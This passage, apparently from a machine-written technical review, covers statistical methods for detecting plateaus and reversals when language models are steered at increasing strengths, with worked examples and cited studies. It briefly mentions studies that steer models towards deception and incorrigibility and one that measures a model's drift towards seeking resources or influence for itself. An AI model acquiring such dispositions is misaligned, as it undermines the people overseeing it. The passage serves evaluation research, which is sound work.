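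Simpson and Margolin (1986), in *Recursive Nonparametric Testing for Dose-Response Relationships Subject to Downturns at High-Doses*, wanted to test for an increase even if the response drops at high doses. In the version that Chen and Wolfe describe, the researcher starts by pairing each observation at the top dose with each observation at the lower doses. If the top-dose observation is higher in fewer than half of the pairs, the researcher drops that dose and repeats the check on the next one down. The researcher then runs a trend test on the remaining doses to see whether the response rises.

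This method works best when the peak is near the top of the range. It keeps a downturn from distorting the test for an increase, but it doesn't test for the downturn. It may not remove the dose at which ratings fall. On line A with the collapse at dose 9, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an answer at dose 9 is still rated higher than a lower-dose answer about 54 per cent of the time, so the procedure would usually keep dose 9.

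The table shows the results of all these methods for the two example curves, using means that lie exactly on the curves and have standard errors of 3 points.

| Method | Curve B, which never falls | Line A with a collapse at dose 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lind–Mehlum, quadratic | Significant fall | No significant fall |
| Two lines, upper line from dose 7 | No fall | Significant fall |
| Two lines, upper line from dose 6 | No fall | No significant fall |
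| Mack–Wolfe | Significant, because of the rise | Significant, mainly because of the rise |
| Simpson–Margolin | Significant rise | Significant rise, dose 9 usually kept |
| Dose 9 against the best earlier dose | No fall | Significant fall |

The direct comparison in the last row is the simplest method and the only one that suits a fall confined to the last dose without depending on a breakpoint. It does not measure the response beyond that dose. The researcher also has to allow for having picked the best earlier dose, as Dunnett's test does, or choose that earlier dose using half of the questions and test the drop on the other half.

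### Evidence from 50 steered behaviours

The broadest evidence of reversals comes from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and impersonations of public figures, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait, how coherent it was and how relevant it was.

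Trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. For most behaviours, the overall slope of trait score against strength was negative, but a minority, mainly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

The slope over this range can be negative even when the vectors push the model the right way at lower strengths. Suppose a trait score rises steadily from 20 to 80 between strengths 1 and 5, then falls steadily back to 20 at strength 20. The best-fitting line has a slope of 15 points per unit over the first five strengths but −1.6 over all twenty, and Kendall's tau changes from 1 to −0.52. Researchers measuring this curve would report excellent control if they stopped at strength 5, but would report that steering backfired if they continued to 20.

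Bas and Novak describe the curve's shape in words and a plot, but don't report a test of the decline or a standard error at each strength. A decline across so many behaviours is unlikely to be noise, but the results don't show which individual behaviours reversed. The differences between categories are less certain than the general shape. Bas and Novak write that personality traits peaked lower than persona archetypes such as pirates, yet in their comparison with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 and archetypes 67.1.

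The turning point also depended on how many examples were used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those made from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. A strength that is too high for one vector may therefore be fine for another that targets the same behaviour.

### Human ratings of joy

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They asked 190 people to rate the intensity of each emotion and how comprehensible the text was, both from 0 to 7, instead of relying only on a model's ratings.

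| Strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean joy rating when steering towards joy | 2.57 | 3.46 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |

The rating rose at every step until the last, when it dropped by 0.80. Over the whole range, disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and fear from 0.85 to 4.80, and neither dropped at the last step. Anger fell by 0.26 and sadness by 0.14 at that step.

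Whether the drop in joy exceeds its uncertainty depends on what counts as the sample. The standard deviations are 2.38 at strength 0.30 and 2.62 at 0.35. If the 190 ratings at each strength are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.26, so the drop is about three standard errors and is significant even after allowing for the choice of the highest earlier dose.

But there were only 19 texts at each strength, each rated by ten people. A few weak texts at 0.35 could each have drawn low ratings from all ten. The study's single-rater reliability for joy was 0.42. If about 42 per cent of the variance in ratings comes from differences between texts, the standard error of the drop is roughly 0.56, and the drop is only 1.4 standard errors. Both strengths used the same 19 prompts, so comparing the ratings prompt by prompt could be more precise, but the published averages don't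 allow this.

Diallo and colleagues tested whether ratings differed significantly across emotions and strengths overall, but they did not test the last step for joy. These participants probably did find the last set of joy texts less joyful, but new texts at the same strength might not produce the same drop.

At a steering strength of 0.35, an automatic emotion classifier scored the joy texts near its maximum, so its scores showed no comparable reversal. The researchers also left out strengths above 0.35, which had often produced incoherent text in preliminary tests. Disgust and fear may therefore reverse at strengths that the study didn't cover.

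### Summaries with repetition and invented facts

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models towards a topic, a sentiment, toxicity or simpler language while the models summarised conversations, news and scientific articles. They used strengths up to 5 in either direction and usually tested 250 texts per setting.

On Llama 8B, all three measures of topical focus rose up to strength 2 and were lower at 5, where the text had degraded. The sweep included no strengths between 2 and 5, so the peak could be anywhere in that gap. Sentiment scores for the same model kept rising up to 5, so whether a reversal appears in a given range can depend on the behaviour being steered.

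As steering strength increased, the text became worse in two stages. At first, the output contained invented facts that fitted the steering, such as positive events missing from the source article. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the target. Strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller models did less damage to that of larger ones.

These stages affect the response score differently. A summary with invented good news is fluent and positive, so its sentiment score rises even though it has become less useful. Repetition can raise or lower the score, depending on the scorer. A classifier that responds to individual words may score a string of happy words highly, while a judge that looks for a meaningful attitude may score it low.

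### What has reversed

A trait score can fall for at least two reasons. The model's text may still make sense but express less of the trait, or it may be so incoherent that the judge detects no trait in it.

The bacterial data have the same ambiguity. Chen and Wolfe explain that high doses of a chemical can kill the bacteria, leaving fewer to mutate. The number of mutant colonies then falls even though the chemical is no less likely to cause mutations in the survivors.

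For language models, a simple formula separates the two causes. If c is the share of outputs that are coherent, then

mean trait score = c × (mean among coherent outputs) + (1 − c) × (mean among incoherent outputs)

A fall in the first mean suggests weaker expression of the trait. If both means stay the same and c falls, the decline comes from breakdown. The formula requires a trait score and a coherence score for every output, because two separate averages don't show which trait scores occurred with which coherence scores.

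In Bas and Novak's experiment, breakdown probably explains much of the decline at the largest strengths, where coherence was close to zero. The cause of the first part of the decline is less clear, because coherence had been falling since the lowest strengths. For joy in the human-rating study, breakdown is a less obvious explanation because comprehensibility fell only slightly. For disgust, comprehensibility fell from 5.83 to 2.77 while the disgust rating kept rising, so people can evidently still perceive an emotion in text that is hard to understand.

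The choice of measure can also produce a reversal. The probability of one word can fall while the concept as a whole becomes more prominent, as the theory of single-token peaks predicts.

### Why dropping incoherent outputs can mislead

Some researchers remove incoherent outputs before averaging the trait scores, as did the study that transferred steering vectors from chat to agents. Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing, along with outputs for which the judge assigned too little probability to any number. The resulting average measures how strongly the remaining outputs express the trait, but a developer choosing a steering strength usually needs to know what happens to all the outputs.

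The filter can also bias the comparison between doses, because it keeps a different set of questions at each dose. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Steering has a modest effect on 50 of them, where the answers have a trait score of 40 and stay coherent. The other 50 score 80, but at a higher strength 45 of those answers become incoherent and are filtered out. The remaining answers score the same as before, yet the filtered average falls from 60 to 44.

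If the questions prone to incoherent answers are instead the ones that score 40, and the others score 80, the filtered average rises from 60 to 76. Filtering can therefore create or hide a reversal, even when steering hasn't changed how strongly any coherent answer expresses the trait.

Comparing only questions with coherent answers at both strengths keeps the set of questions constant, but the result applies only to questions that still get coherent answers under strong steering. When scores are missing, the researcher can still calculate limits on the average by giving every unscored answer the lowest possible score and then the highest. In the first example, the average over all 100 answers at the higher strength must lie between 24 and 69, so it could be up to 20 points below or 25 points above the filtered average of 44.

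An automatic filter based on perplexity may also keep repetitive outputs. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and researchers sometimes treat high perplexity as a sign of incoherence. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, increasing the steering strength from 0.005 to 0.05 lowered the perplexity of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B from 60.5 to 19.6 as its text became repetitive. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 14.9 to about 1,870 as the text became incoherent. A filter that removes only high-perplexity text would remove the incoherent Llama outputs but keep the repetitive Gemma ones.

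### Reporting trait, coherence and both together

A better approach is to keep every output and report, at each dose, how many show the trait, how many are coherent, and how many meet both conditions. This invented example has 100 outputs at each dose.

| Strength | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the trait | 50 | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| Coherent | 95 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Both | 48 | 62 | 42 | 9 |
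| Share of coherent answers that show the trait | 51% | 78% | 84% | 90% |

The number of answers that show the trait peaks at strength 8, but the number that show it and are also coherent peaks at 6. Among coherent answers, the share with the trait rises all the way to strength 10, where only ten coherent answers remain.

The joint count can't be worked out from the separate counts for the trait and coherence. At strength 6, 80 of 100 answers show the trait and 80 are coherent, so anywhere from 60 to 80 could do both. Researchers have to calculate the joint count from the individual outputs, using trait and coherence thresholds they chose before the sweep. For tasks such as summarising, it should also require factual accuracy, because the invented good news that Braun and colleagues found would pass the other two checks.

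The test for a reversal should use the result that matters for the decision. Between strengths 6 and 8, the joint count falls from 62 to 42, which is 2.9 standard errors if the answers are independent. Over the same step, the number of answers that show the trait rises by five, which is less than one standard error.

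## When a real flat top is hidden and when an apparent one is false

A sweep can miss a real plateau or reversal, and a developer may then raise the dose with no benefit or until it does harm. A sweep can also show a plateau where the behaviour is still changing, in which case the developer may give up on a higher dose that would have helped.

### Gaps between doses and sweeps that stop early

The invented sycophancy sweep from the first section reaches a rating of 88 at strength 8 and falls to 52 at strength 10. Testing only strengths 0, 2 and 10 would give ratings of 10, 23 and 52. These rise in order, so ρ is 1, even though the last rating is 36 points below the peak. Strengths 0, 3 and 10 would give ratings of 10, 50 and 52, which look like a plateau at about 50 on a curve that reaches 88. A sweep that stopped at strength 4 would end while the rating was still rising steeply. Collecting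 more answers at the same strengths wouldn't correct any of these impressions.

Researchers sometimes deliberately stop increasing the steering strength before performance levels off. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues studied how much bad training data a steering vector can tolerate in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (March 2026). They corrupted part of the 800 pairs of texts used to build each vector and measured the vector's effect on 200 test questions, for six behaviours and three models. They first tested uncorrupted vectors at evenly spaced strengths from −2 to 2, then chose the largest strength in the region where performance was still increasing.

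This rule suited their purpose because it gave each vector a strong effect that corruption could weaken. But the later experiments tested each combination of model and behaviour only at its chosen strength, so they do not show what happens at the top end of the curve.

The choice of strength also affects how robust a vector looks. If a share p of the pairs have their two texts swapped, each swapped pair cancels a correct one, and the vector shrinks to about 1 − 2p times its original length. Swapping 20 per cent therefore has about the same effect as lowering the strength by 40 per cent. Under the formula behind the sycophancy sweep, this would lower the rating from 88 to 79 at strength 8, but from 71 to 33 at strength 4. Anderson and colleagues found that swapping mainly shortened the vectors. Their conclusion that steering mostly tolerates 10 to 20 per cent corruption might not hold at strengths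 where the curve is steeper.

### Judges that must pick a winner

A judge that must pick the stronger of two texts can make a plateau look like a rise. If it picks at random between near-equal texts, ρ falls slightly. But it may pick consistently for a trivial reason, and then the levels look fully distinct.

Longer replies can hide a real flat top. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to restore honesty or compassion in models that had received malicious instructions. When they added a fixed compassion vector to Llama 3.3 70B, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. A judge with a slight preference for long replies could rank those from the highest strengths first even if they were no more compassionate.

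Showing each pair in both orders, as Labroo and colleagues did, doesn't remove a preference for longer texts, so the researcher should also compare texts of similar length.

### How averaging over prompts hides saturation

Suppose each prompt has a response of 0 below its own threshold dose and 100 above it, and the thresholds are spread evenly between doses 0 and 10. At dose d, a share d/10 of the prompts have switched, so the average response is

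100 × d/10 = 10d

The average rises in a straight line, although each prompt saturates as soon as it responds. Each extra unit of dose adds 100 points to one prompt in ten and nothing to the others. The slope of the average therefore shows how many prompts have thresholds near a given dose, but not how any single prompt responds.

Averaging can also hide a reversal. If each prompt falls back to 0 three units after its threshold, the average rises to 30 by dose 3 and stays there until dose 10. A sweep over those doses shows a plateau at 30 and none of the reversals, even though no single prompt is ever at 30.

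Data from *Genesis Steering* show something close to the straight line. The study steered Tülu 3 8B towards refusal on three sets of 100 harmless requests. The requests from XSTest and OR-Bench resemble harmful ones, while those from Alpaca are ordinary. The model always wrote its most probable text, and a judge gave each answer one label, so each request counted as either refused or not refused at each dose. The table shows the percentage refused with one of the study's vectors. The last row averages the other three.

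| Dose | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 46 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| XSTest | 16 | 46 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5 | 37 | 93 | 100 |
| All three | 21 | 49 | 76 | 98 | 100 |

The combined curve climbs by 28, 27 and 21 points over the first three steps, which suggests a steady effect up to dose 6. In fact, OR-Bench was almost saturated by dose 2, while more than half of the Alpaca requests switched between doses 4 and 6. (The labels don't show whether the probability of refusing also jumped, because the model never sampled its less probable answers.)

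Researchers still average results before analysing them. For example, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses Tan and colleagues' steerability score, a single slope that omits both the thresholds and the levels at which individual prompts saturate.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared the logit difference with and without steering for Llama 2 7B, using 36 behaviours, 500 test questions for each and a strength of 1. For about one third of all questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. Overall, it remained between 29 and 43 per cent for each of the seven kinds of prompt used to build the vectors.

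These figures count any decrease, however small. A vector that only changed the scores at random would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so the shares near 50 per cent, which belong to the least steerable behaviours, may reflect a lack of steering more than a harmful effect. The shares for the six most steerable behaviours are harder to explain this way. Their average logit difference rose by 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the kind of prompt, yet between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of the questions still moved the wrong way.

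When scores rise on some prompts and fall on others, the average curve can take almost any shape. Suppose 70 of 100 prompts rise until dose 5 and then level off, while the other 30 fall by 3 points per unit of dose throughout. Above dose 5, the average falls by 0.9 points per unit, which looks like a reversal although no single prompt rises and then falls. If the 70 prompts instead kept rising by 3 points per unit and the other 30 fell by 7, the average would be flat.

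Resistant prompts can also cause a false plateau. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts barely responded at standard strengths. (The study calls them "anti-steerable", a term that other researchers use for prompts that move the wrong way.) A strength of 8 almost always shifted their logit difference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. An average over all the prompts could therefore level off once the other prompts had responded, then rise again at strengths too high to be useful.

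### When the scale runs out before the behaviour does

An answer that has reached the top of a rating scale can't score higher. In this invented example, a trait's underlying intensity rises by two units per dose. A judge rates the intensity from 1 to 5, with some random variation, and the boundaries between ratings are at intensities of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
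| Underlying intensity | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Mean rating | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Share rated 5 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Over the last two steps, the mean rating gains only 0.3 points, while the intensity rises as fast as before.

A scale from 0 to 100 has the same problem if its instructions define a final category. Herbster and colleagues' honesty judge used seven bands, with 90 to 100 reserved for full disclosure, so an answer that admits everything can't move to a higher band. The practical ceiling may also be below 100, since Llama averaged 93 when instructed to be honest. Its best average under steering was 77, so the average could still have risen, but many individual answers could already have been in the top band.

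The baseline also matters. Anderson and colleagues steered towards incorrigibility (resistance to being changed) because steering towards corrigibility produced a smaller change, which they attribute to the models already being highly corrigible. Their standard measure, the logit difference, has no maximum, so the smaller change may reflect real saturation. On a 1-to-5 scale, nobody could have distinguished saturation from scores that were already too close to 5 to rise much.

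Probabilities flatten near 1 even when the log-odds keep rising, as the log-odds theory of steering predicts. An increase from 0.98 to 0.998 is less than two percentage points, but it cuts failures from 20 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. This apparently flat part of the curve may therefore be the most valuable to an operator who relies on steering to prevent dangerous answers.

At the other end of the scale, sampling can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose its probability rises tenfold from one dose to the next, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. With 100 answers at each dose, the chance of seeing no case is 90 per cent at the lower dose and 37 per cent at the higher one, so the curve will often be flat at zero. When 100 independent answers contain no case, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability is still about 3 per cent.

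The same limit applies to failures at the top. In the refusal data, 100 refusals out of 100 at both dose 6 and dose 8 don't show that the rate had stopped rising, because the true failure rate for similar requests could have fallen from 3 per cent to almost nothing. A larger sample would narrow this range. If the behaviour is one specific answer, the researcher can also read its probability directly from the model.

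### Curves that are flat at every dose

If the response doesn't change with dose, the vector may be the cause. *Genesis Steering* also tested a random direction and a vector built from the answer letters of multiple-choice questions about refusal. On the Alpaca requests, at every dose from 2 to 8, the refusal rate was 1 per cent with the random direction and 2 per cent with the answer-letter vector. Other vectors of the same length raised the same model's refusal rate to 100 per cent, so the flat curves were not evidence that the model resisted steering.

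In 2026 the blogger bamdad reported a flat curve in *Same recipe, different curves*, where a formality vector had almost no effect on Mistral 7B at positive or negative strengths. The blogger rebuilt the vector from different subsets, each with 70 per cent of the training data, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. A sentiment vector for the same model, built from the same share of its data, scored 0.95 and steered successfully. The blogger concluded that the formality vector was noise.

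This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The extraction method uses principal component analysis, which finds a line through the data but doesn't determine which end is positive, so a further step has to choose the sign. If the three values compare three vectors with one another, reversing one vector would make every value positive, with an average of 0.60. That is close to the 0.64 for Qwen2.5 7B's formality vector at the same subset size, which the post treats as a weak but real signal. The problem may therefore have been an unreliable choice of sign.

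The scale is also in doubt. The post describes the formality measure as running from 0 to 5, and Mistral scored 4.83 without steering, which would leave almost no room for a rise. Yet the post reports an effect of 15.6 on the same measure at another layer, where the text was repetitive. A lack of room at the top also can't explain why negative strengths failed to lower the score.

The post's main claim is that the curve's shape depends on the model. For Qwen2.5 7B, formality peaked when the push was about 4 to 5.5 per cent of the activation length, then reversed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept rising until the text broke down, at about 20 per cent. But bamdad used one vector per model and concept, so these curves can't separate the model's effect from the vector's. The stability checks for these two vectors used subsets with 90 per cent of the data. Any two such subsets share at least 80 per cent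 of the full dataset, so high agreement is partly due to the overlap. Using separate halves of the data would be a stricter test.

A steering vector may be stable and still be the wrong one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors built from prompts with explicit instructions stabilised fastest. For most behaviours, ten pairs of prompts gave nearly the same direction as the full data. These vectors still steered no more reliably than the others. A researcher should therefore check the first vector for stability and also try one from a different source before concluding that a model is hard to steer.

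### Modelling individual prompts and ratings

The simplest remedy for averaging is to plot a separate curve for each prompt, or for a random selection if there are hundreds. The researcher can then report how many curves rise, stay flat or fall, and the dose at which each one levels off. If the answers are sampled, each prompt needs several per dose, because otherwise noise will look like a change of direction.

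A *multilevel model* estimates all the prompts' curves together. For a yes-or-no response, a simple version is

log-odds for prompt i at dose d = aᵢ × (d − tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the dose at which prompt i has an even chance of showing the behaviour and aᵢ is how sharply it switches. The model assumes that these values vary between prompts according to some distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its average and spread. It also pulls the estimates for prompts with little data towards the average, so that a few odd answers don't produce an extreme curve.

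This formula separates two explanations that can produce nearly the same average curve. If aᵢ is large and the thresholds are widely spread, each prompt's response switches abruptly. If aᵢ is small and the thresholds are similar, every response changes gradually. Repeated answers to the same prompt can tell the two apart, because a prompt whose response switches abruptly gets nearly uniform verdicts on each side of its threshold. A negative aᵢ describes a prompt whose response moves the wrong way. The normal distribution may fit badly when the prompts form distinct groups, as they do in the refusal data, so those groups need their own averages. If responses can reverse, the formula also needs a second threshold.

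For ratings, an *ordered-response model* treats the categories as ordered without assuming that the distances between them are equal. It estimates an underlying intensity m for each dose and a set of boundaries c between the ratings:

P(rating above k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − cₖ)))

The model uses the share of answers in each category as well as their mean. In the invented example, the share of fives rises from 73 to 95 to 99 per cent over the last three doses. These steps are equal on the log-odds scale, so the model would recover the steady rise that the mean rating hides.

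The model can do this only while some answers are rated below 5, the top category. With 100 answers at dose 6, fewer than one on average would be rated below 5. If every answer gets a 5, the estimated intensity has no upper limit, and the researcher needs a different measure. The model also assumes the ratings are equally variable at every dose. If strong steering makes answers more alike, the share of fives can rise without any increase in typical intensity.

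A good check on any of these models is to repeat the sweep with a second measure that has more room to rise. Anderson and colleagues compared the logit difference with the percentage of questions on which the model chose the intended answer, and with a judge's scores for open-ended text. The three measures mostly agreed about the effects of corruption, though the percentage and the judge's scores were noisier. That agreement is reassuring about the middle of the range, but the logit difference can keep rising after the percentage reaches 100.

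Headroom alone doesn't make a measure useful. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, steering the prompts at strength 8 produced larger logit differences but worse text. A researcher who switches to the logit difference still has to check that the written answers show more of the behaviour.

### Turning pairwise judgements into a scale

Pairwise judgements can also provide headroom, because Elo ratings have no fixed maximum. The Elo system converts the share of comparisons p that one text wins into a distance:

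gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a draw counts as half a win, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every comparison, so the order of the comparisons can affect the result. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on scientific questions, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the comparisons at once with a logistic regression, and resamples the comparisons to get confidence intervals.

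On this scale, a plateau is a set of levels with only small gaps between them. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests treating items less than 50 points apart as practically tied. At a gap of 50 points, the stronger text wins 57 per cent of the time. Showing that two levels are within that margin requires at least 133 independent comparisons, even if each level wins exactly half.

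To score their prompts in 2024, Zhou and colleagues inspected rated sentences and chose a lowest and a highest target rating, Rmin and Rmax, for each quality, such as anger. For n requested levels, numbered from c = 0, the ideal rating at level c is

Rmin + c/(n − 1) × (Rmax − Rmin)

Their *calibration error* is the average absolute distance between the achieved ratings and these ideal ratings. They don't score the achieved range separately, so a top level that falls short of Rmax counts as calibration error. A second measure, the standard deviation of ratings at the same level, shows how consistent the control is across questions.

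A plateau raises the calibration error but barely lowers ρ. Suppose ten levels should run from 1,000 to 1,900 points, but the ratings stop rising at 1,600. The last three levels miss their targets by 100, 200 and 300 points, so the calibration error is 60 points, while ρ is still 0.97. But a model that was 60 points too high at every level would have the same calibration error and no plateau. So the researcher still has to plot the ratings against the requested levels, as Zhou and colleagues did.

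They also chose the wordings for each model from a larger set of candidates, using separate questions and a score that rewarded low calibration error. GPT-4's calibration error for anger was 0.51 with its selected wordings, compared with 1.00 for a fixed set of wordings shared by all the qualities. Selecting wordings this way is sensible for building a control, but it tends to straighten the curve, so a plateau that a list of near-synonyms produces before selection may not appear afterwards.

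Elo distances measure how reliably a judge can tell texts apart, which is not quite the same as how much the texts differ. If a judge notices a tiny difference 95 per cent of the time, the gap is over 500 points. If one text wins every comparison, the gap has no finite estimate, and the researcher has to add texts of intermediate intensity. The library of rated sentences from Zhou and colleagues can supply these.

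Herbster and colleagues later applied the same idea to steering strengths. For each method and trait, a judge compared pairs of responses drawn from five to seven strengths and from the unsteered model under honest or compassionate instructions and under malicious ones. The researchers randomised the order within each pair, fitted Bradley–Terry ratings and resampled the comparisons 1,000 times. They used the ratings only to confirm the order of strengths given by the 0-to-100 scores. They could also have used the rating gaps between the highest strengths, with their intervals, to test for a plateau, though only in overall quality, because the judge considered coherence as well as the trait when choosing the better response.

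## Designing and analysing a sweep that can show the top end

Suppose a steering vector's true response curve is curve B, 10 + 80d²/(d² + 4), but the researcher testing it doesn't know this. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100, and the ratings at each dose have a standard deviation of 15. The researcher wants to know whether the response has levelled off by the highest dose that still gives usable text. The answers are independent unless stated otherwise.

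### A pilot to find the range

A pilot needs few answers but a wide range of doses. *EthoCRED*, a framework for studies of how pollutants affect animal behaviour, typically recommends making each concentration about 3.2 times the one below it, and at most ten times. A pilot for the steering vector could use doses 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27, with 30 answers at each. The expected ratings at the first four doses are 10, 26, 65 and 86, each with a standard error of 2.7, so the half-maximal dose must lie between 1 and 3. If most answers at dose 27 are incoherent, the researcher can try dose 12. If coherence has started to fall there, the researcher can take 9 as the top of the working range.

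Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly suggest first finding the largest strength before clear degeneration, such as output that no longer depends on the prompt, and then looking below it for the strength that best expresses the concept within a set limit on lost quality. That is a good way to choose a strength, but a sweep meant to detect a reversal also needs at least one strength beyond the limit.

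A flat response at low doses is no reason to stop widening the range. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers. The dose was the share of harmful answers, and the response was how often the model declined to seek extra resources or influence for itself. Up to a dose of 75 per cent, this rate stayed within about two points of the rate after training on correct advice alone. It was 8.7 points lower at 90 per cent and 12.1 points lower at 100 per cent. Kaplan had tested the 100 per cent dose first, so the flat stretch was not mistaken for the whole curve.

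The flat stretch also depended on the model's step-by-step reasoning being switched on. With it off, the same trained versions shifted steadily, by 4.7 points at 25 per cent and 42.9 at 100 per cent. If users can change a setting like this, the pilot should test the model with it on and off.

### Where to place the doses

Statisticians call a design *D-optimal* if its doses, and the share of answers at each, minimise the joint uncertainty about all of a curve's parameters. For a plain Emax curve, Aletti and colleagues give a D-optimal design with a third of the answers at each of three doses: the lowest, the highest, and the dose whose response is halfway between the responses at those two. If the lowest dose is zero, the middle one is

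top dose × ED50 / (top dose + 2 × ED50)

With an ED50 of 2 and a top dose of 9, that is 1.4. *Saturated locally optimal designs under differentiable optimality criteria* (2014) reports that the best design for estimating ED50 on an Emax curve is also the best for estimating ED90 or any other ED value. This doesn't hold for a Hill curve, where ED90 also depends on the exponent h.

*Simple, robust and near optimal designs* (Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider, 2026) gives a D-optimal design for Hill curves that splits the answers equally among four doses. The doses are zero, a very high dose, ED50 multiplied by e^(1.04/h), and ED50 divided by e^(1.04/h). For curve B, the last two are about 3.4 and 1.2.

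The next table shows how dose placement affects precision on curve B, with 200 answers at each of four doses. The standard errors are approximate and apply when the researcher fits a Hill curve with all four parameters unknown.

| Doses | Standard error of the ceiling | Standard error of ED50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.2, 3.4, 5 | 4.8 | 0.18 |
| 0, 1.2, 3.4, 9 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1.2, 3.4, 20 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
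| 0, 4, 6, 9 | 5.4 | 0.53 |

Raising the top dose from 5 to 9 makes the estimate of the ceiling much more precise. Moving the middle doses to 4 and 6 makes the estimate of ED50 about six times less precise, because the only dose left on the steep part of the curve is at its far end. Moving them also triples the standard error of the ceiling, because the data no longer show how sharply the curve bends.

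Four doses are still too few to check whether a Hill curve is the right shape. The curve has four parameters, so it can usually pass exactly through four means, leaving no residuals to reveal a plateau of the wrong shape or a reversal. A single high dose with a mean of 86 could be on a plateau, on a slow rise or past a peak, and telling these apart requires several doses above the expected saturation point. For laboratory tests, *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation* (Sebaugh, 2011) recommends using a half-maximal dose (ED50) defined by the curve's own lower and upper levels only if at least two doses lie beyond each bend.

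The optimal doses also depend on ED50 and h, which the researcher is trying to estimate. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider tested their designs over a wide range of true values. The four-dose design had an average efficiency of 0.47, where 0.5 means that a design needs twice as many answers as the best one. The compromise they recommend averaged 0.73. It puts 19.6 per cent of the answers at zero, 19.6 per cent at the maximum feasible dose and 7.6 per cent at each of eight doses spaced evenly around ED50 on a logarithmic scale.

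That compromise needs adapting for steering. For curve B, its eight middle doses would run from 0.35 to 11.5, past the top of the working range. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider warn that the design performs poorly when the maximum dose falls among the others, and that the usual designs and analyses fail if the response reverses. A very large steering strength would therefore be a bad choice for the maximum, because the broken text it produces could make the ceiling look low.

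A reasonable sweep for this vector is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12. Doses 1 to 3 locate the ED50, dose 5 is where the curve bends, doses 7 to 9 test for a plateau, and dose 12 tests for a downturn.

### How many answers to collect

On curve B, the true difference between doses 8 and 9 is 0.94 points. With n independent answers at each dose, the estimated difference has a standard error of 15 × √(2/n). The researcher has chosen a margin of five points for the equivalence test. To show equivalence, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and 5.

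| Answers at each dose | Standard error | Expected 90% interval | Chance of passing the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | −4.0 to 5.9 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.1 | −2.5 to 4.4 | 48% |
| 200 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.4 | 85% |
| 240 | 1.4 | −1.3 to 3.2 | 90% |

These intervals are centred on the true difference. In a real sweep the observed difference will be higher or lower by chance, and the interval will move with it. With 100 answers the expected interval fits inside the margin, but fewer than half of such sweeps would pass. A power calculation has to allow for this sampling error. For 90 per cent power, a good approximation is

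answers at each dose ≈ 2s² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / (margin − true difference)²

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and the true difference is taken as positive. The required number grows quickly as the true difference approaches the margin. To show that dose 7 is within five points of dose 9, where the true difference is 2.3, the researcher needs about 520 answers at each dose. For dose 6, with a true difference of 4.2, it is about 6,600.

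Showing that the curve is still rising is a different task. By the sample-size formula for detecting a difference in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, detecting the last 0.94 points in 80 per cent of sweeps would take nearly 4,000 answers at each dose.

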